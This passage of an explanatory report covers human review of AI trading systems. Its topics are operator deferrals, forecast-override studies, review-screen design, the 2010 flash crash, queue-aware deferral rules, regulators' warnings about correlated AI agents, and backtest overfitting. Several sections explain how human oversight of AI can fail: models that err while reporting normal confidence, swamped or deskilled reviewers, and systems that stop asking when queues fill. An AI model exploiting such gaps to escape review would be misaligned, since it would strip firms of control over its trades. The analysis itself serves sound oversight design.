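Deferred trades also reach the operator without much context. An operator who had made every decision that day would know why the firm holds its current position and what has been in the news. If the system made the earlier decisions, the operator has to learn this while the price moves. Citigroup's covering desk had a similar problem, because it was looking at alerts about another desk's orders, which it did not ordinarily monitor.

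The cases that most need human review may never reach an operator. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual situations, because it may fail to detect them or have no mechanism for handing them over. A model can also fail while its uncertainty scores stay normal, as the stock ranker did. The operator then reviews the noisy cases while the system trades on its confident mistakes without review.

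Operators may also lose skill over time. A trader who used to make 50 decisions a day and now gets one deferral has much less practice, mostly on cases where luck decides much of the outcome. The two deferral experiments can't show how serious this is, because each took participants about half an hour or less. Behaviour can change a lot over longer periods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who followed a new risk tool at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks.

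### Overriding forecasts at work

The largest body of evidence from real workplaces concerns sales forecasts. Software predicts demand for each product, and staff can change the number before the company orders stock. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. Staff changed 75 percent of forecasts on average, and 91 percent at the food manufacturer.

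At three of the companies, the changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes tended to help, probably because people risked them only when they had good information, such as news of a coming promotion. Small changes made little difference or increased the error. Reductions helped more than increases, and over a third of the increases were in the wrong direction. If staff had made only the reductions, the error would have dropped by more than 20 points. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) analysed these companies' data in more detail in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* and attributed the pattern to optimism.

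At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32 to 65 percent. But the staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent shortages rather than the most likely sales. A trading firm would make a similar mistake if its operators rejected trades to limit risk and it scored those rejections as predictions that the price would fall.

A later study, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favourable to human judgement. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that staff changes to the software's forecasts improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. It found little evidence that staff made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues.

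Letting operators reduce a position but not enlarge one is a sensible way for a trading firm to limit risk, but the sales figures aren't evidence that it would raise profits. Sales staff have reasons to be optimistic about their own products, while a trader may be too cautious.

### AI advice on investments

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 400 South Korean employees who choose their own pension investments. Each employee divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio recommended by AI and could revise their choice.

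About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Of the participants, 81 percent made changes, and 95 percent of those moved towards the advice, covering about half the distance on average. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on the Sharpe ratio.

Making their own choice first may have helped these people avoid simply accepting the system's recommendation, but every participant did so, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered. Moving halfway toward the recommendation also doesn't mean that they judged it well, because an operator who always does this will give bad advice too much weight and good advice too little. Choi and colleagues cite research by Balakrishnan and others, who found that the weight people give to an algorithm's prediction depends only weakly on how informative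 the prediction is.

### What operators may know

The case for deferral is that a person may know something the model doesn't. In some of these experiments that was unlikely, because people saw the same photographs as the model. The clinicians had more information, including the patient's history and physical examination. When the system deferred, they made the right decision 55 percent of the time, while the model's withheld predictions were right about 11 percent of the time. But the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which no working system could do.

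Investment firms say their managers add this kind of knowledge. In Institutional Investor's *Did the Model Do Anything Stupid*, Michael Hunstad of Northern Trust Asset Management credits portfolio managers with a third of the excess return on one of the firm's rule-based share strategies. He gives the example of the crashes and grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX, which a person can react to before they appear in a model's data. The estimate is the firm's own, and the firm has an interest in showing that its managers are worth paying for.

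*Mimicking Finance*, a working paper described in investingLive's *Bloomberg* (2026), used a neural network to predict whether mutual fund managers would buy, sell or hold each share in a given quarter. The network was right about 71 percent of the time. The decisions it failed to predict were more closely linked to good performance, which suggests that some managers have insight beyond the usual patterns. But those managers chose when to depart from the pattern, while an operator has to decide every case the system sends, even without any useful knowledge about it.

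Comparing whole funds doesn't show what happens when a person overrules a model on selected trades. *Man vs. Machine*, by Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, compared hedge funds run by rules with funds run by human judgement. LeCompte's *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?* gives the results for 9,137 funds between 1996 and 2014. Among funds that bet on broad economic trends, the rule-based ones earned 4.9 percent a year after fees and adjustment for risk, against 1.6 percent for those run by human judgement. Among share funds, the figures were 1.1 and 1.2 percent.

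Firms could use their own records to check whether people decide better on these cases, but many don't. CFA Institute's *Bridging the Fundamental Quant Divide* (2022) reports that people often override or update quantitative models, but that firms that test those models thoroughly seldom test the human decisions the same way.

### The review screen

A review screen should make it easy to see what the trade is, why it needs a person and what the person can add. For the 1,000-share purchase, it might look like this:

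| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Order | Buy 1,000 shares at no more than $100.02 |
| Total value | $100,020, or 5 times the usual order |
| Position afterwards | 1,400 shares |
| Reason for deferral | Takeover news 10 minutes ago, not in the model's data |
| Price since the signal | Up 3 cents |
| Time left | 4 minutes, after which the order lapses |

The order's total value should be at the top because a mistake in size can cost far more than a wrong forecast. The system should calculate it from a working price feed and block the order if no price is available. At Citigroup, the most important warning was easy to ignore because the price was missing.

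A firm can cut the number of alerts by combining those with the same cause, and can sort the rest by the money at risk. Citigroup could have replaced 711 lines with one showing that the basket was 4,440 times the desk's soft limit of $100 million. Simply deleting alerts is dangerous, as the second monitoring team's filter showed. Even a clear total may not be enough, because the trader also clicked through the box that showed $196 billion, so orders that nobody should approve need a hard block.

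The Serengeti results suggest telling operators that the system has deferred, but not which answer it favoured. Bondi and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for other tasks. The model's probabilities can still be useful, so a reasonable compromise is to ask for the operator's view first and then show the probabilities, which takes a few more seconds. This works only if the operator can choose the direction of the trade, because a proposal to buy already reveals the model's prediction.

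Half of the pension savers saw a short explanation with the AI's recommendation, but it had no detectable effect on how closely they followed the recommendation. The explanation described the general logic of the portfolio. A reason for deferral can be more specific and tell the operator what to check, such as a takeover announcement or a missing price, but no experiment here tested whether that helps. The screen should also state that a deferral is not a recommendation to reject, although similar wording did not prevent the missed treatments in the clinical study.

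If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faulty orders and their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent will get past both. But if both rely on the same wrong number, they will tend to miss the same orders, and the second review adds little. Citigroup had two monitoring teams, and neither stopped the sales. The trader found the error on a risk screen that calculated the position separately. A second reviewer should therefore use a different source of data and should not see the first reviewer's answer. Because a second review takes time and money, it is worth doing only for large orders.

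A firm can test its operators by planting invented faulty orders in the queue, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching the market, and counting how many the operators catch. If one order in a thousand is faulty and an operator reviews 20 a day, a real fault comes up about once every 50 days. One planted fault a day would give the operator regular practice and the firm a rough estimate of the catch rate. With 50 planted cases and a true catch rate of 80 percent, the standard error of that estimate is nearly 6 percentage points.

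*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people with cases where the system is known to be wrong. A little such training may not be enough. Participants in the Serengeti experiment practised on ten examples, including one with a wrong prediction, but wrong predictions still misled them.

The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. A firm that judges operators by how many reviews they complete, or blames them for every rejected trade that would have made money, will get more approvals. Judging operators over many decisions reduces the pressure to approve.

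For every deferred trade, the firm should record the system's proposal, the operator's decision and reason, and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an operator reviews 200 proposals at a cost of 0.5 basis points each and rejects 80. If the rejected trades would have lost an average of 3 basis points, the rejections saved 240 basis points and the reviews cost 100, for a net gain of 0.7 basis points per review. If the rejected trades would have gained an average of 1 basis point, the firm lost 0.9 basis points per review.

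Written reasons are harder to collect than they seem. In a survey of forecasters cited by Fildes and Goodwin, 69 percent of companies said they recorded why staff changed forecasts, but none of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Good records can still help. In the 2025 study of sales forecasts, statistically correcting for the staff's habitual biases improved accuracy.

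A firm needs about 150 decisions to distinguish an operator who is right 70 percent of the time from one at the break-even rate of 62.5 percent, if the gap must equal two standard errors. At two deferrals per trading day, that takes 15 weeks, and the market may have changed by then.

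## What happens when many systems stop and ask at once?

A review that takes a few minutes does one firm little harm if the rest of the market carries on as usual. In a sharp fall, many firms' systems can stop at the same moment for the same reason, and the market then loses buyers while people work out what has happened. The best-documented case is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, describes the sequence of events.

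### The futures market runs out of buyers

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The company set its algorithm to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Any burst of trading therefore made the algorithm sell faster, even if other traders were only passing the same contracts back and forth.

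By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,700 a minute. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that investors reducing their holdings had sold a net 80,000 contracts since 2:32, while those adding to theirs had bought about 50,000, which left about 30,000 for other traders to buy.

The traders who normally fill such gaps could take only a small part of the selling. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-mini account to identify intermediaries, who buy and sell all day without building up large positions. The intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on the day of the crash or the three days before it. Arbitrageurs took some of the rest by buying futures and selling shares or index funds, which moved the selling into the stock market.

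At 2:45:28 the remaining orders to buy E-minis came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the algorithm would have used them up in 23 seconds. Software at the Chicago exchange operator CME then paused trading for five seconds. According to CME Group, the contract reopened with a bid of 1,056.50 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

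The fund's algorithm kept selling as the price recovered. It sold the remaining 40,000 contracts by 2:51, more than twice as fast as before. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the fall by itself, and the number of buyers also mattered.

### Private pauses in the stock market

Share prices kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms that normally supplied bids and offers had systems that paused when prices moved beyond a preset limit, so that traders and risk managers could assess the market before resuming trading. These pauses were close to deferral, but a price move triggered them instead of a low confidence score.

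People at these firms told CFTC and SEC staff that they then checked whether the prices might come from faulty data, how the moves affected their positions and losses, and whether their systems could handle the volume. Because so many securities were falling together, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

They also worried that exchanges would cancel some trades but not others. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $10 and sells them at $15, and the exchange later cancels the purchase as an obvious error. The firm still has to deliver the 1,000 shares it sold. If they now cost $40 each, it loses $25,000 instead of making $5,000.

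After these checks, some firms quoted wider spreads or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their securities. Brokerage firms that normally filled small investors' orders in-house sent most of them to the exchanges instead, which added sell orders where buyers had left.

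Market makers who were required to keep quoting could do so with "stub quotes", prices so far from the market that they expected nobody to trade at them. Once the other bids were gone, orders to sell at any price reached these quotes, and some shares sold for one cent. Some buy orders were filled at $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Many came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

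### The dispute over the cause

CME objected to the emphasis on the fund's sale. In its reply, which Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes, it pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the algorithm ran. It also argued that market sentiment was already poor and that the orders were legitimate hedging.

Share of volume is a weak defence, though, because a contract that passes through ten traders counts ten times. The intermediaries' limit of 6,000 contracts is a better measure of how much selling the market could take without a large fall in price. CME's point about conditions before the sale has more support. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who found abnormal "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before the crash, a sign that market makers were trading against better-informed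 traders.

The futures records don't show that high-frequency traders left during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. For high-frequency traders, the relationship was the same during the crash as on the three previous days, but it changed for the slower market makers. High-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, so they were not dampening price moves on ordinary days either.

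In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) report what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, so a large seller in one market had to rely on the buyers there. In a summary for INSEAD Knowledge, they add that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were the first to crash. The data company Nanex argues that none of the fund's orders was priced to trade at once, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half were market orders, which trade at the best available price.

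In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the 2010 flash crash by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. His orders probably did not cause the crash, since a large sale in a thin market could account for the data without them.

Most of these explanations can be true together. There is good evidence that firms paused and withdrew, but it comes mainly from interviews about the stock market. Nobody has measured how much smaller the fall would have been if they had stayed.

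### How prudent limits combine

Suppose ten market makers each leave when volatility reaches their own limit, and the limits run from 1.0 percent to 1.9 percent in steps of 0.1 percentage points. A shock raises volatility to 1.0 percent, and the most cautious firm leaves. The market is now thinner, so prices move more. Whether more firms leave depends on how much volatility each exit adds.

| Firms gone | Next firm's limit | Volatility if each exit adds 0.15 | Volatility if each exit adds 0.05 |
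|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.15% | 1.05%, and nobody else leaves |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.30% | |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.45% | |
| 10 | None left | 2.50% | |

If each exit adds 0.15 points to volatility, volatility always passes the next limit and all ten firms leave. If each adds 0.05, only the first firm leaves. Firms keep leaving when each exit adds at least the gap between one limit and the next, which is 0.10 points here.

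A larger shock can still spread when each exit adds only 0.05 to volatility. If the shock takes volatility to 1.25 percent, three firms leave immediately and raise it to 1.40. Two more then leave and raise it to 1.50, and a sixth leaves and raises it to 1.55, which is below the seventh firm's limit. Three of the six firms left only because earlier exits pushed volatility past their limits.

Each exit probably does more damage when fewer firms remain, since losing one firm of ten matters less than losing one of two. If volatility is inversely proportional to the number of firms still quoting, the first exit raises it from 1.00 to 1.11 percent, the second to 1.25 percent and the third to 1.43 percent, and all ten firms again end up leaving.

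Each firm may have tested its limit carefully on past data. Leaving at 1.0 percent might have saved it money every time, because the other nine firms stayed and the market recovered. But the test can't show what happens if the other nine adopt similar limits.

Rising trading costs can add to the chain by raising confidence thresholds. In the earlier example, a rise in costs from 2 to 4 basis points lifted the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70. When market makers leave and spreads widen, systems with correctly set thresholds therefore drop signals they would have traded a minute before, including some buy signals.

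Differences between firms help prevent one exit from triggering the next. With limits 0.20 points apart, only the first firm would leave, even if each exit added 0.15 points to volatility. A firm can also withdraw in steps. If each market maker halves its orders at its limit instead of leaving, and that adds 0.075 points instead of 0.15, volatility rises from 1.00 to 1.075 and does not reach the second limit.

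### The operator's queue

The same shock also overloads the people who receive the questions. Suppose an operator can review two requests a minute, and requests and review times vary at random. At one request a minute, the average time from request to answer is 1 / (2 − 1), or one minute. At 1.8 requests a minute, it is 1 / (2 − 1.8), or five minutes, although the operator still has some spare time.

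If a market fall produces ten requests a minute for 15 minutes, the operator reviews 30 of the 150 requests in that time and leaves 120 waiting. The last of these waits an hour. If requests then return to one a minute, the queue shrinks by one a minute and takes two hours to clear.

A time limit shortens the queue, but most answers can still come too late to be useful. If requests lapse after ten minutes, the operator can answer at most 50 of the 150. An operator who takes the oldest first reaches the tenth request four minutes after it arrived and the twentieth after eight. In the earlier example, where half the remaining price move disappeared every ten minutes, asking lost money if the answer took more than about seven minutes. Only the first 17 answers would come in time.

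Taking the newest request first works better in this case, because the operator then reviews only requests less than a minute old during the burst. But ignoring older requests is still arbitrary, so the operator should start with the requests that have the most money at risk among those that haven't gone stale.

More staff would also help, but a firm would need five operators just to keep up with ten requests a minute. On an ordinary day, with one request a minute, they would be busy only a tenth of the time. Many of the 150 requests are probably about the same question, such as whether the fall is real or a data error. The firm can group those requests so that one person answers once for all the orders affected.

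### Making the system ask less when people are busy

Most research on learning to defer assigns a fixed penalty to each question. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies what to do when questions also delay one another. Its setting is social media, where a model keeps a post, removes it, or sends it to a reviewer. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month for each reviewer.

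Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds. The model removes posts that look clearly harmful, keeps those that look clearly harmless and sends the ones in between to people. Lykouris and Weng criticise this because the thresholds don't change when many more posts arrive or reviewers go home. Borderline posts may also be the wrong ones to send, because a type of post that is harmless on average can be worth reviewing if a few examples are very harmful.

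Their rule compares the harm a review could prevent with the delay it would cause. Let r be the expected loss per period if the model makes its better choice, keeping or removing, without a reviewer. Let ℓ be the number of periods for which people will view the post, and Q the number of similar posts already waiting. The model sends the post for review when

w × r × ℓ > Q,

where w sets how much weight to give to errors compared with delay. When the queue is short, even small risks go to a person. When it is long, only large ones do. Reviewers then take the next post from the type with the most waiting, adjusted for how long such posts take to review.

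Lykouris and Weng proved that sending every post to human reviewers, or sending none, can lead to an average loss that grows in proportion to the longest time a post stays relevant. They measured the loss against a benchmark with the same number of reviewers. With their rule, the upper bound on the average loss grows only with the square root of the longest time a post stays relevant, so making that time a hundred times longer raises the bound tenfold. In simulations, the rule also did much better than rules that ignored the queue.

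A trading firm could use a simple version by charging each new request $5 for every request already waiting. If a review is worth 1.5 basis points, it is worth $150 on a $1 million order, so the system requests a review as long as fewer than 30 requests are waiting. On a $100,000 order, a review is worth $15, so the system requests one only if fewer than three are waiting. Within the first minute of a burst, small orders stop reaching the operator.

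The research assumes that reviewers are always right, but trading operators make mistakes. Because the model learns only from posts that people review, the research also reserves one place in the queue for a post that is useful mainly as training data. A trading firm needs this less for training its forecasts, because later market prices show whether they were right. But if small orders never reach an operator in a busy market, the firm won't learn how well its operators judge them.

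When the queue is full, the system has to trade without an operator or use its default action, such as cancelling. If every firm's default is to cancel, the market still loses its buyers, even if a good queue rule protects the operators.

### Shared models and the worries of central banks

The ten market makers were safer when their limits were far apart, but central banks worry that AI will make firms' decisions more alike. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that traders could take increasingly correlated positions if they rely on a few open-source or purchased models, on the same data, or on very similar designs. In a crisis, they might then sell together. Firms that had borrowed to invest would be the most exposed, because falling prices can force them to sell more.

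The Bank reports that when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) asked people in the industry about the risks of generative AI in capital markets, they cited herding and market concentration most often. Their answers are informed opinion and do not measure herding. The Bank also cites reasons to expect the opposite. Better risk management could make forced sales rarer, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from around the world, noted that more customised investments could reduce correlations.

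Warnings became more frequent in 2026:

- In April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told lawmakers that it was testing whether AI agents might herd and amplify selloffs, according to Insurance Journal (2026).
- In June, Breeden gave a speech on the subject, *Agents of change* (2026). Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Breeden doubted whether firms could rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does.
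- In November, Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned about traders using a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, as EconoTimes reported in *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).
- Also in November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

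Some official warnings about AI concern risks other than herding. The warnings from the FSB and from US and Canadian regulators covered in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) focused on high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks.

There is more concern than evidence about the risk of many systems stopping and asking at once. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk at that time from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

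The same article gives the results of a survey of financial firms by the Bank and the FCA, published in October 2026:

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey shows that most firms using agents still keep people in control of at least some decisions. Operator queues could therefore matter more in a crisis, because many firms' agents would be requesting approval at the same time. The survey doesn't show how many agents trade, since it covers financial services generally and a firm can appear in several rows.

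In Zhang's test of share recommendations, three language models from competing companies made almost the same errors. Whether similar errors would lead to simultaneous selling depends on how much money is invested on such models' recommendations and what limits the firms set. The Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are studying this in Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers into a simulated market.

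### Halting everyone together

When a firm pauses on its own, it withdraws its bids while other traders go on selling. The five-second futures pause was an exchange halt, so sellers had to stop too, and buy orders had time to build up.

CME's software halts trading when a chain of stop orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than 6 index points, or about 0.6 percent. During the halt, traders can submit, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a single price at which trading restarts, as at the start of each day. The halt lasts between 5 and 20 seconds, depending on the contract, which is enough time for algorithms to adjust but hardly enough for a person to read a warning.

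Longer halts, usually called circuit breakers, give people time to decide. Before 3:25 p.m., US stock exchanges all stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. An operator who reviews two requests a minute can answer 30 during a 15-minute halt, and because prices stand still, the answers don't go stale in the same way.

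After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators also introduced pauses for individual shares and banned stub quotes. The current rule keeps a share from trading outside a band around its recent average price, and pauses it for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. Pausing individual shares addresses a problem from the crash, when trading halted in one futures contract but continued in thousands of shares that had lost their usual buyers.

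The main argument against circuit breakers is that they can speed up selling before they trigger, which economists call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam made a version of this argument in 1994. Suppose the market is down 6 percent, and an investor would prefer to sell gradually over the next hour. Selling everything now costs an extra 0.5 percent in slippage. If there is a 40 percent chance of a halt, and being unable to sell during it would cost 2 percent on average, waiting has an expected cost of 0.8 percent. The investor sells now, which pushes the price closer to the halt and gives other investors the same reason to hurry.

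China's experience in January 2016 fits this argument. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall in an index of large companies, and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On two of the first four trading days, the index fell 5 percent, and its loss reached 7 percent within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators then suspended the rules. Bad economic news and worries about the currency could also have caused the rush to sell, so these two days don't prove that the halts caused it.

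The design of a halt affects the strength of the magnet effect. China's two halt levels were only 2 percentage points apart, so when trading resumed at minus 5 percent, investors knew they might soon be unable to sell until the next day. Traders have little reason to rush to trade before a five-second pause, and CME's is also harder to predict because its trigger depends on the orders waiting in the market.

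Private pauses can have a magnet effect too if other traders can guess the limits. A trader who expects market makers to leave at 1.0 percent volatility has a reason to sell at 0.9 percent. A firm can reduce the effect by keeping its exact limits secret and retreating in steps. It can't on its own arrange a common pause with its competitors, so its crisis plan should cover what its operators will review first if the exchange halts trading and which orders the firm will keep in the market if the exchange doesn't.

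## What can a test on past data show?

A backtest, which runs the strategy on past market data, is the cheapest way to try out a threshold. It can show what the system's signals would have earned at recorded prices. But the results can easily be too good, because the designer can look at them, change something and run the test again.

### Testing forward in time

In many fields, researchers split their cases at random into a training set and a test set. With market data, a random split would let a model train on Wednesday's prices and then predict Tuesday's. A walk-forward backtest keeps the data in order, and a system with a confidence threshold needs three successive periods:

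1. Train the model on, say, 2019 to 2022.
2. Run it on 2023, correct its confidence scores and choose the threshold.
3. Freeze the model, the threshold, the assumed costs and the default for unanswered orders.
4. Run the frozen system once on 2024, and record every trade, abstention and deferral.
5. Move all the periods forward by a year and repeat.

The second period has to be separate because a model looks more accurate on data it has trained on, so a threshold set on that data would be too low. The test years together form one long record. Chalkidis and Savani's test on metal futures worked this way, and *When Alpha Breaks* used 109 such rounds.

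If a training period ends with 2022, a 20-day prediction made on its last day has its outcome in January 2023, so training on it gives the model information from the next period. Dehkordi and colleagues counted a prediction only if its whole horizon fell inside its period. They also left out the first five trading days of each evaluation period.

They also enforced the rule that the test runs only once. Before the test, they computed a cryptographic hash of their plan, settings and code, which would change if anyone altered a file. A software lock released the 2026 prices only if the hash matched, and logged every access. On two quarters of 2025 data that the model had not trained on, the rank correlation between its readings and the day's share moves had averaged 0.055 and 0.065. On the locked 2026 data it was 0.020, which could be chance. The two good quarters were therefore weak evidence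 about the next seven months.

### Data as they stood at the time

A backtest needs point-in-time data, limited to what the firm could have known at each simulated decision. Suppose a company reports earnings of $2.00 a share in February and corrects the figure to $1.60 in August. If the database overwrites the old number, the simulated system uses the $1.60 figure in February and sells six months before any trader could have known about the correction.

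To prevent this, the firm must keep every version of a figure, along with the date it was published and the date the firm's own systems received it, which may be later. The design by Torres and colleagues therefore admits a document only if it was published and had reached the system before the forecast. For news, Dehkordi and colleagues treated an article stamped only with the hour as available at the end of that hour, and dropped running market stories that editors update under the original time stamp.

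Labels that a data supplier adds later can leak future information in a less obvious way. In the same study, the best signal in the 2026 test had a rank correlation of 0.055 and came from a model that used a supplier's topic tags. The supplier had produced the tags after the events, so the researchers treated this result as an upper limit because it might reflect later information.

Past data that leave out delisted companies can make returns look better than they were, which is called survivorship bias. Suppose that out of 100 shares, 10 become worthless in a year and the other 90 gain 8 percent. A database of the survivors shows a gain of 8 percent, but an investor who held equal amounts of all 100 lost 2.8 percent. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that this bias distorts annual returns by 0.1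 to 0.9 percent. The distortion is probably larger for a system that buys after sharp falls, since the missing companies are the ones that kept falling.

The choice of shares can introduce hindsight into a backtest even when the prices are right. *When Alpha Breaks* includes delisted shares where data exist, but it selects from a fixed list of AI-related companies, some of which went public after the backtest's 2016 start date. Nobody could have drawn up that list in 2016, so some of the strategy's high returns may come from knowing which companies would matter.

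Costs can change the result more than any of these, as they did for Dehkordi and colleagues' confidence-based strategy. Another of their strategies, which closed its positions the same day, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.35 before costs and −6.03 after.

The same strategy can also have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs (*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, 2026). A firm can check for this by running the final strategy in a second program.

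### The best of 100 strategies with no skill

Even with clean data, a firm can choose a strategy that was only lucky. A strategy that does no better than chance has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data. That is 1 for one year of data and 0.45 for five. The more of these strategies a firm tests, the higher the best measured ratio is likely to be.

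To find out how far, take N independent strategies with no skill and measure each result in standard errors, so that each is a draw from the standard normal distribution. Let z(q) be the value that a draw stays below with probability q. On average, one of the N results lies above

b = z(1 − 1/N).

For N = 100, b is z(0.99), or 2.33. Beyond b, the expected number of results falls roughly exponentially. It drops from 1 to 1/e over the distance

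a = z(1 − 1/(eN)) − b,

which is 2.68 − 2.33 = 0.35 here. The expected number of results above b + ta is therefore about e⁻ᵗ, and the chance that there are none is about exp(−e⁻ᵗ). This is also the chance that the best result is below b + ta. Under this distribution, the average of t is the Euler–Mascheroni constant γ, about 0.577, so the best result averages b + γa. Written out in full, this is

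E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) z(1 − 1/N) + γ z(1 − 1/(eN)).

Among 100 strategies with no skill, the expected best result is 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35 = 2.53 standard errors. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) uses this formula to work out how many trials a given amount of data can support.

| Independent trials | Best result, in standard errors | Sharpe ratio on 1 year | Sharpe ratio on 5 years |
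|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

*Average best result when no strategy has any skill.*

A firm that tries 20 thresholds on each of five models has already run 100 trials, before it varies the holding period or the list of shares. Abandoned versions count too, because the firm would have kept them if they had done well.

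The results of these 100 trials are correlated, though, because nearby thresholds such as 0.60 and 0.61 select almost the same trades. If every pair of trials has a correlation of ρ, the average best result is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, it falls from 2.53 to 1.13 standard errors, about what five independent trials would give.

Bailey and colleagues show the effect with artificial prices. They generated 1,000 days of a random walk, in which no pattern can predict the next move. They searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades once a month, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the stop-loss and the direction. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search put the chance of no skill below 1 percent. The formula gives about 1.9 for 8,800 independent trials and 1.27 for 100. The search may therefore have amounted to about 100 independent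 trials, although one run can't measure that number precisely.

Bailey and colleagues also criticise testing on held-out data, because the method doesn't account for how many versions were tried before. This is fair if a firm returns to the same held-out data after each failure. If a useless strategy has a 5 percent chance of passing, 20 independent attempts give a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. But testing one strategy once on new data is a single trial, however many versions the firm rejected earlier. It is hard to prove that nobody looked at the data before the test. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the following six months of data.

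Searching past data for stronger results can mislead badly. After their main test, Dehkordi and colleagues looked for conditions under which the signal seemed stronger, such as the type of news or agreement between models. Of 75 combinations of model and condition, 8 passed a strict rule on both quarters of 2025. The best trading version had a Sharpe ratio of 6.8 before costs in the second quarter. In 2026, 5 of the 8 signals changed sign, and every trading version lost money after costs. By the formula, the best of 75 useless independent strategies would average a ratio of about 5 over such a short period, so 6.8 was less impressive than it looked.

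### Correcting for the number of trials

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turn the formula into a test. Let S be the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, such as per day, and let S₀ be the average best ratio among N useless strategies. S₀ is E[max] multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. With T periods of returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a standard normal draw is below

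(S − S₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + (g₄ − 1)S²/4).

Here g₃ is the skewness of the returns and g₄ is their kurtosis, which is higher when extreme returns are more common. The denominator is larger for a profitable strategy that usually makes small gains but occasionally suffers a large loss, because a short record may not contain such a loss.

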